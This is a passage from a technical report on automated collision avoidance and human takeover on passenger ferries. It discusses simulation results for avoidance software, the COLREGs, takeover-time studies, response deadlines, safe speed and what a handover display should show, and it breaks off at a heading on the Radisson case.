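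The researchers ran an encounter between three ships near the Danish island of Anholt, changing only AIM's TCPA limit (18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes), and recorded the manoeuvre it proposed for the ship that had to give way. Starting later should require a larger turn in the same direction, but AIM proposed different kinds of manoeuvre, perhaps partly because it also counted a nearby buoy as a danger.

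The size of the safety zone mattered as much. When the tanker's zone was twice as large as the container ship's, the tanker turned as well, although Rule 17 required it to hold its course at first. In another run, the container ship was due to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker, outside its own small zone but inside the tanker's large one. AIM on the container ship kept changing its assessment of whether the tanker was a danger, and eventually turned the ship to starboard. The turn brought the container ship's predicted track into the tanker's zone, so the tanker turned sharply to starboard. The container ship then turned to port and followed the tanker round.

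Overtaking went even worse, because the ship being overtaken never kept its course and speed under any settings, though Rule 17 requires it. Simple head-on meetings all ended in a safe pass. But in one run with shallow water to starboard, AIM turned a ship to port, against Rule 14. With other settings it turned the ship to starboard as required, but shrank the ship's safety zone to fit the space. When the researchers placed a stationary fishing boat in the gap, the ship passed about 260 metres from the shallows.

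Weber and colleagues trace some of this to AIM having "no memory" of the encounter. Once it has changed the route, it measures every new danger against the changed route and disregards the situation that led to the change. In one run, a ship recognised that she had to give way to a second ship. The second ship's planned route avoided all traffic, so her software found no encounter, and she turned to port at her next waypoint. Both ships then recalculated while turning, and Weber and colleagues warn that such calculations can loop without reaching a solution. The 2019 design avoids part of this problem because it keeps a label on a vessel until she has passed.

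The three-ship tests reused encounters that officers had handled on a simulator in an earlier Lighthouse project. When AIM used its default zones and SHIPMAN steered one or two of the ships, the tracks were fairly orderly and resembled the officers'. Other settings produced erratic tracks. The officers' tracks were orderly throughout, even though officers have their own habits and may interpret the rules differently.

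This comparison is based on looking at the tracks, as Weber and colleagues did not measure how orderly they were. They also stress that AIM was unfinished and not intended to steer by itself. The simulations had calm water, good visibility and near-perfect data, which should have made the software look better. They show that two ships with individually reasonable settings can confuse each other, but not how often this would happen with a finished product. The three companies behind the *Olympia Dream Seto*'s avoidance system may have come across such differences when they compared their versions.

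### Do the rules need numbers?

The argument for putting numbers in the rules comes mainly from people who write or study the software. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* criticised the rules for lacking measurable quantities, which would help a programmer who has to set a TCPA limit.

Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, examines the vague phrases in the COLREGS one by one and concludes that the rules should stay general and the software should contain the numerical limits. He argues that a treaty with such limits would be very long and still miss cases, that ships and training change, and that courts need room for interpretation. A programmer could instead derive the limits for a particular area from AIS records of how ships there behave.

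Weber and colleagues raise several objections to that. AIS records leave out the wind, the visibility, radio conversations and boats that do not transmit. A safety zone drawn from them shows how closely ships passed, but not when or why they acted. The records also include many cases of ships breaking the rules. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 days of Norwegian traffic in which ships passed about 0.6 miles apart and acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the CPA, with a wide spread, compared with the 12 minutes the English courts expect.

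Local custom makes the objection stronger for ferries. Porathe reports that the ferries between Helsingborg in Sweden and Helsingør in Denmark usually keep out of the way, even when the rules make them the stand-on vessel. An officer on a fast ferry from Gothenburg told him that the ferry avoided "everything that moves" because it could manoeuvre so quickly. Software trained on such records would learn to break Rule 17, but software that followed the rule strictly would surprise skippers who expect the ferry to turn.

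Others hold that the existing rules are workable. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* reports that software from MAXCMAS, a project whose partners included Lloyd's Register and Queen's University Belfast, could follow the rules and avoid collisions even when the crews of approaching ships interpreted them differently. The developers refined the software using the crews' reactions on linked bridge simulators. The finding is encouraging, but it comes from the team that built the software. Hannaford and colleagues, in the survey of deck officers described earlier, also concluded that the rules should not be quantified.

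*Safety of autonomous shipping* proposes that ships transmit their intended routes so that traffic managers could keep them from getting close enough for the steering rules to apply. This might work for four ferries and a few cargo ships on the Sognefjord, but yachts and kayaks would not be transmitting their routes.

Being too predictable is also a risk. *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (2024) warns that human navigators sometimes depart from the rules to avoid danger, whereas current algorithms follow them strictly whatever the other navigator intends. Someone who knew how the algorithms worked could use this to push vessels off course or even hijack them. On a ferry route, the offender would more likely be a jet skier who has learned how close to come to make the ferry stop. Publishing exact limits in a treaty would make such interference easier.

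The Lighthouse results support common tests for the software more strongly than they support adding numbers to the COLREGs. Some of the worst behaviour, such as the overtaken ship that turned, broke a rule that is already clear. More precise wording would not have prevented it, but a test before approval could have. Numbers in the treaty would also bind the skipper of a small yacht who has no radar and can't measure a TCPA. Weber and colleagues call for universally accepted standards for autonomous ships and for testing them in simulations with human-crewed ships.

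Such standards could include a few shared numbers, like the angle at which a head-on meeting becomes a crossing, without changing anything for the yacht. They would not settle what a ferry should do on a route where everybody expects her to give way, so the developer would still need to ask the people who sail there.

### What should trigger a call

The MASS Code does not list the events that should prompt a call to the navigator, but the ways the software fails suggest five such events.

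- The ferry is about to leave her operating limits. Wind is easy to measure, visibility much less so. Porathe notes that an automated ship needs sensors for visibility just to know whether Rule 19 applies, and that a ship in clear air may be dealing with one hidden in a fog bank. He suggests comparing radar with camera images. A ship that appears on radar where the camera shows only grey is a reason to call, even if the visibility meter on the mast shows two miles.
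- Sensors fail or disagree. A dead camera raises its own alarm, but a radar and an AIS signal that put the same ship in two places may not. The system should also call when the possible error in the CPA is large enough to turn a safe pass into a collision.
- No acceptable manoeuvre remains. The *Greenhopper* handles this properly by calling for help or stopping. When the middle layer of the 2019 design finds no solution, it reuses its last one, and nothing in the design tells a person. The call should also come when the only manoeuvres left would break the rules. In one Lighthouse run, AIM marked a turn to port by the stand-on vessel as contrary to the COLREGs, and then carried it out.
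- The encounter is unclear. Signs of this include a label that keeps changing, a vessel that may or may not be under sail, and a ferry that must hold on for one ship and give way to another. A designer can count how often the software has changed its classification or its route in the last few minutes, and call when the number passes a limit. That would have caught the container ship that kept reassessing the tanker.
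- Another vessel is breaking the rules. The software can detect that a give-way vessel is still on a steady bearing. The call should come while the ferry is still only permitted to act, and not when the bottom layer is about to swerve. In the 2019 design, a stand-on ferry's navigator might learn of the problem only from the turn itself.

Several reasons to call the navigator can arise at once. A fog bank may hide a yacht, degrade the cameras and change the applicable rule within the same minute. A single tone labelled "take over" would leave the navigator to work out which vessel is involved and what the software can no longer do, so the alarm should show both.

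A system that calls for help in every doubtful case will call too often, which is why staff at the German Bight traffic centre had muted their alarm. To find out when intervention is warranted, researchers chose eight difficult situations from the records of 1,010 ferry crossings on Storfjorden, in north-western Norway, and asked experts whether a person should take over rather than let the system carry out its proposed manoeuvre. Seven deck officers then faced all eight situations on a bridge simulator, 56 runs in total. In each run, the officer saw a notice that the system had found a possible conflict, with its intended route shown on a chart, and had one to two minutes to decide before the manoeuvre began. The researchers had drawn up the manoeuvres in advance, making some deliberately poor, and used no real avoidance software.

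The seven officers did well in simple encounters, where the chart made the system's reasoning plain, and worse in complicated ones. One officer took over in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. All seven took over in one situation, and the experts agreed that they should. In another, five took over from a manoeuvre that the experts considered sound. In that situation, a ferry that should have held her course gave way to a larger cruise ship, which is common in practice but confusing to anyone trying to work out who should do what. The officers' ratings of how well they understood the system's reasoning showed no clear link with how often they chose correctly.

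With seven officers, the figures can only be rough. The method also calls for leaving out any situation on which the experts disagree, since there would be no correct answer to score against. That is reasonable for an experiment, but those are the encounters in which a navigator most needs help, and performance on a real fjord might well be worse.

The short notice was a compromise. The researchers reasoned that an earlier call would require predicting the other vessels' movements further ahead, and would therefore produce more false and missed alarms.

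## How long a takeover takes and when the call must come

The officers in the Storfjorden trials had one to two minutes before each manoeuvre. That is more than enough time to press a button, which takes seconds, but a person who must also understand the traffic and choose a sound manoeuvre may need several minutes. An alarm designer who allows only for the button press will call the navigator too late to act in ample time. The figures below come from simulators and seafarers' memories, and none come from a car ferry in service.

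### Trials on a simulated ferry

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built the *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry, to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim by itself. For *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues had 32 people supervise a simulated version of the ferry from a control room ashore. Half were licensed navigators who worked on Norwegian coastal ferries, and half regularly played video games.

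When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, as the real one does. Stopping put it in the path of a second boat, which was travelling at about 5 knots and would hit the ferry unless the operator intervened. The operator had either 20 or 60 seconds from when the second boat set off to prevent the collision.

With 60 seconds, everyone took over before the collision. With 20 seconds, the share who managed it depended on the workload and on whether the system gave a warning:

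| With 20 seconds available | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry to watch, fewer than ten boats | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries to watch, fifteen boats | 75% | 0% |

Ten sessions, all with 20 seconds available, ended in a collision before the operator had taken over. Three more ended in a collision after the takeover.

These trials timed operators only until they switched to manual control, so the table shows who switched in time but not what they did next. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the quality of each takeover, calling it adequate if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of a boat and the ferry. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69% with a minute available and 20% with 20 seconds. Only a quarter to a third of the operators who had a minute kept that distance from both boats after taking over.

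*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment. Each participant first took over when the system asked, and later had to spot a danger and take over unprompted. Veitch and colleagues call the first a "handover" and only the second a "takeover". Participants did worse when they had less time, when they supervised three ferries and when they had no decision support. Half an hour of passive watching bored them more than five minutes did, but the effect on performance was minor. Neither the navigators nor the gamers outperformed the other group.

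That last result is not very surprising, because steering a small ferry around two boats with a joystick takes quick hands, which video game players have. Participants did not have to work out which of two ships had to give way, or judge from a steady bearing that another officer had failed to act, so the result is weak evidence that a ferry company could do without licensed navigators.

The samples are also small. Every share in the table is a multiple of a quarter, so some may come from only four sessions. The harder condition combined more ferries with more boats, so it is unclear which of the two made the results worse. Cheng and colleagues treat the fifth factor as a warning, while Veitch and colleagues treat it as decision support, so it is also unclear whether the operators benefited from the alarm itself or from the information that came with it.

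For a larger ferry, the most useful finding is in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where everyone failed. A centre at Lavik may one day supervise four ferries, and if the system missed a danger, the operators there would be in much the same position as that group. The distances do not apply to such a ferry, because the *milliAmpere2* makes 3 knots, while a 120-metre ferry at 10 knots covers almost her own length in 20 seconds.

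### Officers, captains and rivermen

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) cites the NTNU study by Cheng and colleagues and *Takeover time* (2024) for takeover times of "around or more than 20 seconds". In the second paper, Shyshova and colleagues report their first experiments on highly automated inland vessels. The citation makes the NTNU result look more precise than it is, because Cheng and colleagues chose 20 seconds as a test condition and concluded that people most likely need more. Both studies also assume that the person taking over is already in the control room. River vessels, like fjord ferries, have little room to manoeuvre, but they mostly travel along the waterway, while a ferry has to deal with traffic from both sides.

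Wróbel and colleagues wanted to estimate how long someone away from the controls needs to take over. They reasoned that a master called to the bridge by the officer of the watch is in the same position as a person whom an automated ship wakes for help, because each must find out what is wrong and take charge of a ship that has been running without him. In an online questionnaire, 47 master mariners estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call.

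Some estimates were well above the average. The longest for an emergency was 10 minutes, and nine of the 47 masters said five. At 18 knots, a container ship travels 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The masters' estimates had practically no correlation with their experience.

The masters also described actual calls. In their most recent emergency, they needed 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3. In their most stressful call, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. The five-minute margin in the stressful calls is a difference between averages, so a slow master with a short deadline could still run out of time. Collision avoidance was the most common kind of stressful call. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers called too late in these encounters, since masters have dealt with many similar ones.

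These findings rest on what 47 men remembered and how quick they think they are. The figure includes a walk that a ferry's navigator avoids by staying on the bridge. The walk would matter if a company let the only navigator aboard do paperwork in a cabin during the automatic part of the crossing, since three minutes out of 20 is a large share.

Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency*, tested students, officers and captains on a ship-handling task in which they took control without notice. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, so they could not assess the traffic beforehand. The students and officers who avoided a collision responded relatively quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, and acted to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they gathered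 information first.

A fast response was therefore not a sign of skill. The students were gaining time to assess the situation, much as Rule 8(e) recommends, while the captains were assessing it. A designer who measured only reaction times would rank the students above the captains.

Research on cars has found the same gap between noticing and understanding. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the British government's website about drivers of automated vehicles, gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds and notes that people perceive simple things quickly and take longer over complex ones. These times are of little use at sea, because a driver mostly needs to know what is in the next hundred metres of road, while a navigator needs to know where several ships will be in ten minutes.

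### The button and the decision

| Trials | Start and end of the measured time | Result | Fit to a car ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | From the start of the danger to the switch to manual control | 60 seconds always enough, 20 often too short | Right task, but a tiny, slow ferry |
| Konishi and colleagues | From sudden transfer to the first response | Captains slower than students and officers | Good for a navigator who was not watching |
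| Wróbel and colleagues | From the call to being ready to decide | 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency, 10 at most | Includes the walk to the bridge |
| Storfjorden simulator | Fixed at one to two minutes; officers decided whether to take over | Good decisions in simple encounters, worse in complicated ones | Real ferry routes, and only seven officers |

Only the Storfjorden trials tested whether the decision was right. They suggest that a minute is a reasonable allowance for an attentive navigator who faces one ship on a steady bearing. A minute is probably too short when several vessels are involved, when the navigator has not been watching, or when he has to check for himself whether another vessel is giving way. Two to five minutes seems more realistic for planning in those cases, although no experiment has established that figure.

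Before moving the controls, the operator has to notice the alarm, find the other vessel, work out the ferry's role in the encounter, check what the system is already doing and choose a manoeuvre. The operator can switch to manual at any point in this sequence. Switching at the start gives a short takeover time, but it leaves the ferry under manual control before the operator has chosen a manoeuvre.

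### The response deadline

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, proposed a method that turns such figures into a requirement. The three researchers work at SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian institute. They compare two times for the same situation:

- The maximum response time, $T_{\text{MR}}$, is the longest that the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
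- The response deadline, $T_{\text{DL}}$, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself.

The arrangement is safe if

$$T_{\text{DL}} > T_{\text{MR}}.$$

The inequality compares the slowest person's response with the earliest failure because an average on either side would miss many of the cases that matter. Rødseth and colleagues give rough values for $T_{\text{MR}}$ of one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task and 20 minutes for someone asleep. The actual values depend on the company's procedures.

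While the system steers, it has to detect that the deadline is approaching and call the operator at least $T_{\text{MR}}$ in advance. It keeps control of the ship while it waits. If nobody has taken over by the deadline, the ship goes into a minimum risk condition, for example by stopping and holding its position. Rødseth and colleagues avoid calling this a safe condition because a ship that has stopped at sea may still be in danger.

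A system that cannot calculate its own deadline does not qualify, and the operator then has to judge how long he can safely leave the controls. This will be the case at Lavik in the year before the ferries get automatic collision avoidance. Without that function, the deadline for traffic is zero, so the navigator cannot stop watching at all.

Each automated function has its own deadline for handover, and the navigator must take over by the earliest one. If the avoidance software can manage for another eight minutes, but the docking system has failed and the ferry will reach the berth in three, the navigator has three minutes to take over, whatever the traffic display shows.

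The method needs two additions before it fits the collision rules. Rødseth and colleagues leave "safe" for the designer to define, and for a ferry the deadline has to be the last moment at which action still meets Rules 8 and 16. The ferry also needs time to respond after the navigator has moved the controls. If $d_{\text{act}}$ is the distance between the vessels at which the ferry must be on her new course or speed, $c$ their closing speed and $T_{\text{ferry}}$ the ferry's own response time, the call has to come at a distance of at least

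$$d_{\text{call}} = d_{\text{act}} + c\,(T_{\text{MR}} + T_{\text{ferry}}).$$

$T_{\text{MR}}$ is hard to estimate because it is a maximum, and experiments can show only that nobody has exceeded a limit so far. If 30 people in a row take over within a minute, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, by statisticians' usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an operator called once a day would miss the deadline about every ten days. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes without a failure. No laboratory will run that many trials, so the figure will have to come from drills and logged calls on the ferries themselves.

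The deadline is uncertain as well. Rødseth and colleagues concede that nobody can generally know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation. Suppose a motorboat is running parallel to the ferry, 300 metres away, at 20 knots. It poses no danger on its present course, and a system that extends its track in a straight line will calculate a long deadline. If it turns towards the ferry, it arrives in about half a minute. The inequality holds until the turn and fails immediately afterwards. A designer can guard against this by calculating the deadline for the worst turn each nearby boat could plausibly make, but in summer the deadline would then be a matter of seconds for most of the crossing, so in such traffic the navigator has to be watching already.

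For an operator ashore, $T_{\text{MR}}$ also depends on the data link. When the link is down, the operator cannot take over, so the response time is infinite. In a study of remote navigation on inland waterways, MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, similarly concluded that a competent operator has to remain in the wheelhouse to regain control in time unless there is a reliable fallback, such as an automatic mode that can hold a safe position or track. A passenger ferry will have crew aboard anyway, so $T_{\text{MR}}$ is then the response time of the crew member who would take over, who may be on the car deck when the link fails.

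### A worked example

A ferry is heading north at 10 knots, and a ship on her starboard bow is heading west at 12 knots on a collision course. The ferry must give way. The two are closing at 15.6 knots, or about 8 metres per second.

When the call must come depends first on the distance at which the ferry must act. One mile, Cockcroft and Lameijer's figure for the start of a close-quarters situation between ships in sight of one another, is barely defensible. At that distance the collision is 3 minutes 50 seconds away, and the ferry can still pass half a mile clear by turning about 70 degrees to starboard or by stopping, if either is assumed to be instantaneous. The English courts' general figure of 12 minutes corresponds to 3.1 miles.

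The next table gives the distance at which the call must come for five response times. The third column adds a minute for the ferry to manoeuvre. This is a cautious allowance for a ship of moderate size, since *Verity*'s sister ship could turn through 90 degrees in 56 seconds.

| Time the navigator needs | Action at 1 mile | Action at 1 mile, plus a minute for the ferry | Action 12 minutes before collision |
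|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.1 miles | 1.3 miles | 3.2 miles |
| 60 seconds | 1.3 miles | 1.5 miles | 3.4 miles |
| 2.9 minutes (masters' average) | 1.8 miles | 2.0 miles | 3.9 miles |
| 5 minutes | 2.3 miles | 2.6 miles | 4.4 miles |
| 10 minutes (masters' longest) | 3.6 miles | 3.9 miles | 5.7 miles |

With a fast navigator, the choice of when the ferry must act matters far more than his response time. Increasing the response time from 20 to 60 seconds moves the call by less than 0.2 miles, while replacing the one-mile limit with the courts' 12 minutes adds more than two miles. A company is therefore wrong to concentrate on cutting response time while leaving the action distance at a programmer's default.

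When the navigator is slow, his response time mostly determines how early the call must come. If he needs five minutes and the ferry needs one, the call has to come almost ten minutes before the predicted collision. The system would have to call him as the ramp goes up to warn of a ship that the ferry will meet in the middle of the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, so he might as well steer that crossing himself.

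*Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Kato, 2026) describes an alert used in simulator exercises on a container ship in *MEGURI 2040*, the Japanese programme that includes the *Olympia Dream Seto*. The system calls people in when another vessel's TCPA falls below 12 minutes and its CPA is less than about 0.7 miles ahead of the ship or 0.2 miles on the other sides. In the example above, that alert would sound at 3.1 miles. If action at one mile is acceptable and the ferry needs a minute to respond, the navigator has about seven minutes, which is enough for nearly every master in the survey.

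By the English courts' yardstick, the same alert leaves the navigator no time, because it sounds when the give-way vessel should already be turning. A system that resolves most encounters by itself could act at 12 minutes and call the navigator only for the rest, but those are the encounters for which he needs the most time. The exercises also assumed daylight, visibility of at least ten miles and winds of no more than 5 metres per second, and a ferry's alarm has to work in worse conditions too.

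### The stand-on ferry

When the ferry is the stand-on vessel, the navigator must be ready by the time Rule 17 allows him to act, but he must not act before then. In the earlier example of a ship that approached from port and failed to give way, this period lasted roughly two and a half minutes. If the system calls at the start of the period, a navigator who needs 60 seconds to take over has about a minute and a half left to manoeuvre, while one who needs 2.9 minutes isn't ready until after the period has ended.

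The call to the navigator has to come while the ferry must still hold her course and speed, perhaps eight or nine minutes before the predicted collision. He needs that time to follow the other ship's bearing, and he should not touch the controls yet. A "take over" alarm at nine minutes would invite the early turn that Rule 17 discourages, so the message should be that a ship with a duty to give way has not yet done so.

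### The cost of calling early

Doubling every figure would reduce the danger of a late call, but it would also cause more unnecessary calls, because longer forecasts are less accurate. Nine minutes before a predicted collision, most give-way ships are still going to give way, and the system would call the navigator about every one of them. He would soon want to mute the alarm, as the staff of the German Bight traffic centre did.

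In a review of research on road vehicles, Liang, of Delft University of Technology, found evidence that outcomes improve once the time available exceeds what the driver is predicted to need, but get worse again if it becomes unnecessarily long. The proposed remedy is for the vehicle to predict how long the driver will need in the current circumstances and add a buffer, instead of using a fixed warning time. On a ferry, the prediction could use things the system can observe, such as the number of vessels nearby, the visibility and how long ago the navigator last touched a control or acknowledged a message.

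The weakness of this idea is that the prediction is least reliable for a navigator who has drifted off, so a buffer that is right on average will be too short for him. The review describes the shape of the relationship but does not give the turning point in seconds. A navigator can use an extra three minutes to study the traffic, which a driver at 100 kilometres an hour cannot do, so a ferry should probably err towards a longer buffer, as long as early calls are few.

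One way to limit calls to take over is to have another person check possible dangers first. In Kato's exercises, one remote operator watched the ship, looked for signs of danger and reported them. A second decided when to begin an evasive manoeuvre and carried it out. The watcher can check every doubtful contact and dismiss most of them, and the person who takes over starts with a colleague's account of the situation. Kato did not time the operators. The 16 deck officers who took part filled in questionnaires on the skills each job requires, and they stressed seagoing experience for both. The arrangement doubles the staff, which weakens the hope that automation will ease crew shortages.

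### Safe speed

All of this assumes that the system detects the other vessel from miles away. The ferry's sensors may not detect a small boat without AIS, low in the water among waves, until it is a few hundred metres away. If they detect it at 500 metres and the closing speed is the same 8 metres per second, the collision is 62 seconds away, and a navigator who needs a minute to take over has two seconds left to avoid it.

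Suppose the ferry can stop from 10 knots in about two minutes, as *Verity*'s sister ship did, and loses speed at a steady rate. The boat reaches the ferry's track 62 seconds after the sensors detect it. If the ferry starts braking at detection, its bow is still about 80 metres short of the crossing point when the boat gets there. If it starts 20 seconds later, its bow is about 40 metres short. If it starts 60 seconds later, the two collide.

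Slowing down in advance helps less here than one might expect, because most of the closing speed belongs to the boat. A ferry at 5 knots instead of 10 would gain only 13 seconds. It helps much more with something that is hardly moving, such as a kayak or a swimmer's float directly ahead. With the same brakes, these are the highest speeds from which the ferry can stop in time:

| Delay before braking | Object detected at 500 metres | Object detected at 250 metres |
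|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 knots | 9.0 knots |
| 20 seconds | 11.2 knots | 7.5 knots |
| 60 seconds | 8.7 knots | 5.3 knots |
| 5 minutes | 3.1 knots | 1.6 knots |

The Lavik–Oppedal ferries will average about 9 knots. If their sensors can detect a kayak only within 250 metres, a ferry at that speed would have to start braking immediately. A double-ended ferry may well stop in a shorter distance than a small cargo ship, and it can also turn, so a designer should use figures from the ferry's own trials. But even with better brakes, a longer delay before braking would lower the safe speed, and with a five-minute delay no usable speed would be safe.

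Rule 6's list of factors for a safe speed does not include the time the person in charge needs to take over, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the rule's purpose seems to require counting that time. If a ferry can stop in 300 metres but travels another 300 before anyone reacts, her stopping distance is 600 metres, and a court that considered only her braking distance would leave out half of it.

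The justifiable speed therefore depends partly on the navigator's attention. In the table, a ferry whose sensors find a kayak at 500 metres could justify 11 knots if the navigator stands at the window with his hand near the controls, but less than 9 if he is at a desk. The company can choose either arrangement, but it should write the choice into the operating limits. A timetable that assumes 11 knots is incompatible with giving the navigator paperwork during the crossing.

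Fog changes the conditions from those in the left-hand column to those in the right, or worse. Radar may still detect a steel ship at several miles, so the time available for a takeover hardly changes for large vessels, but it drops sharply for kayaks. If an operating limit gives a single figure for visibility, that figure should be based on the smallest craft that uses the fjord.

### Letting the system act first

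In the example of the boat at 500 metres, braking at once works better than handing over to any plausible navigator. Where the time budget is shorter than the longest response time, the system has to begin the manoeuvre and call the navigator at the same time. If it calls first and acts only when nobody answers, it loses time needed to avoid a collision. The students and officers in the Japanese trials gained time with their first action, and software can do this sooner.

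Stopping the ferry automatically before the operator takes over works only if the stop is safe for every vessel nearby. In the NTNU trials, the ferry stopped for one boat and ended up in the way of another. A designer who counts on an automatic stop to give the operator more time must have the software test that stop against all the other traffic. If the test fails, the operator has only the shorter time available without the stop, and the ferry should not have been going that fast with nobody at the controls.

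The action also has to suit the ferry's role. If the ferry must give way, the rules usually require it to slow down early or make a bold turn to starboard, and the software can start either without waiting. If the ferry is the stand-on vessel, the software has to keep course and speed until Rule 17 permits action, and it can use the interval to sound the five blasts and call the navigator. A ferry that braked for every motorboat on its port side would break the rule several times on a summer's day, and local skippers would soon rely on it to brake.

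In either case, the navigator may take over a ferry that is already slowing or turning, and if he cancels the manoeuvre by mistake, he loses the margin it gave him.

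## Transferring control, and what happens when the transfer fails

A navigator who cancels the system's turn by mistake at least has control of the ferry, but one who presses the takeover button may wrongly believe that he has it. The master of a Québec ferry made that mistake in October 2024 while changing from one bridge console to another, and discovered it 250 metres from the wharf. On an automated ferry, it is also possible that nobody responds when the system signals for someone to take over.

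### The steps of a takeover

When the system asks for a handover, it and the navigator have eight steps to get through:

1. The system sounds an alert and shows which vessel or fault caused it. It goes on steering.
2. The navigator works out the situation from the display and the window: the ferry's role, the other vessels, what the system is doing and how long he has.
3. He acknowledges the call. This silences the alarm but should not cancel the fallback manoeuvre, the action that the ferry takes by itself if nobody takes control. People sometimes acknowledge an alarm and then do nothing about it.
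4. He takes control. The software stops moving the rudders and thrusters, and every console shows who is steering.
5. He proves that the controls answer, by moving a lever slightly and watching the indicators for thrust and rudder angle.
6. He makes one clear change of course or speed, or lets a turn that the system has already begun run on.
7. He checks the effect until the other vessel is past and clear.
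8. He returns control to the system once it is back within its operating limits, and stays at the console until he has seen it steer.

In an unprompted takeover, the navigator takes control without an alert after noticing something that the system has often missed, so the display may not show the reason for the takeover.

Checking that the controls respond is the easiest step to skip, because it takes a few seconds and the navigator may have few to spare. At the closing speed of 8 metres per second in the earlier example, the ships get 40 metres closer in five seconds. If there is no time for a separate test, the first manoeuvre can serve as one, as long as he watches the indicators as well as the other ship. The software should release control only when the navigator's console is live, because releasing it earlier would leave nobody steering if the console is dead.

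### How officers hand over a watch

Ships already have procedures for passing control from one person to another. Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz (2021), in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, used two of them, relieving a colleague and calling the master, as models for taking over from software. They worked on B ZERO, a German project to let a cargo ship sail for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge. They interviewed four experienced officers, two of whom had also been masters, about both procedures. In workshops with the system's developers, they then adapted the procedures by replacing the officer who gives up the watch with a machine.

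The result is two procedures, depending on whether the officer could foresee that the ship would leave her operating limits:

| | Expected takeover | Unexpected takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | One officer relieves another | The officer of the watch calls the master |
| Example | The ship approaches shallow water | The ship must act quickly to avoid a collision |
| When control changes | At the end, after the briefing and checklists | Early, once the officer has confirmed his identity |
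| System in the middle of a manoeuvre | The officer postpones the takeover | The takeover goes ahead |
| Help with the decision | Traffic picture with hints about the relevant rules | The same, plus the critical vessel, the room to manoeuvre and one or more proposed manoeuvres |
| Paperwork | Before the takeover | After the danger has passed |

A ferry needs one handover procedure for expected events, such as approaching a fog bank that the navigator saw from the berth, and another for unexpected events, such as a yacht suddenly turning.

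The early change of control in the unexpected takeover is harder to justify, as it only loosely resembles a master taking over from the officer of the watch. Under the STCW convention, the officer remains responsible after the master arrives on the bridge, until the master says specifically that he has taken over and both understand this. The officer can therefore keep avoiding the other ship while the master assesses the situation. In the model, the navigator takes control before seeing the critical vessel, the available room and the proposed manoeuvre. That makes sense if the software can no longer steer safely. Otherwise, the software should keep steering until the navigator is ready to take over and says that he has done so.

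Officers also refuse handovers. STCW forbids an officer to hand over the watch to someone he believes is unfit, and the relieving officer must wait until his eyes have adjusted to the dark. Hochgeschurz and colleagues wanted the system to make sure that the officer was capable of taking over, but left open how it could do so, since at present one officer judges this by looking at the other. Their unexpected takeover omits this check. A ferry company can at least help preserve the navigator's night vision by dimming his screens and keeping him out of brightly lit rooms during a crossing.

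The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching handovers on the test ship or in a simulator, so they based the model on what four people remembered doing. The model is a reasonable checklist for a display designer, but it is not evidence that officers who follow it take over faster or better.

### What the display has to show

In the earlier example, a ferry heading north at 10 knots has to give way to a ship heading west at 12. The system calls when they are two miles apart. The navigator needs roughly this:

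| Item | In this encounter |
|---|---|
| Who has control | The system |
| Reason for the call | A yacht lies where the ferry would turn, and may be under sail |
| Vessel to avoid | Cargo ship, 50 degrees on the starboard bow, 2 miles |
| CPA and TCPA | Zero, in 7 minutes 40 seconds |
| Rule applied | Rule 15: the ferry gives way |
| Planned manoeuvre | 70 degrees to starboard, in 3 minutes 50 seconds |

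The chart should also show the yacht and every other vessel nearby, along with how close the planned turn would bring the ferry to each one. The countdown shows the navigator how long he can keep looking before the system acts.

If the display names the collision rule the software is applying, the navigator can catch a mistake quickly. For example, if it shows Rule 14, which covers ships meeting head-on, and he sees the other ship's side instead of her bow, he knows that the software has misjudged her heading. But a navigator in a hurry may simply accept the named rule. It is safer to also show the evidence, such as the other ship's heading and the last few minutes of her bearing, so that he can check the rule against it.

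Experiments give only partial support for such explanations. A warning or decision aid helped the operators in the Trondheim control-room trials, but the Storfjorden officers who felt that they understood the system's reasoning did not clearly make better choices. A designer can conclude that pointing out the danger helps, but it is much less certain that explaining the software's choice also helps, and asking officers if they liked the explanation won't show whether it does.

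*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulator study in which people trusted a conversational system on the ship's radio less than they trusted a human officer.

Every explanation also adds to the navigator's workload, because he has to judge it as well as the traffic. In the German model, an unexpected takeover requires 13 kinds of information, from engine status to tide. If he needs three seconds to find and read each one, he will spend 39 seconds, about two-thirds of a one-minute takeover allowance, before he looks out of the window. In that time the vessels in the example close by more than 300 metres. The six items in the table would take about 18 seconds on the same assumption. The rest can be shown at the press of a button, except for anything that limits what he can do next, such as a failed thruster.

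### The *Radisson* at Québec

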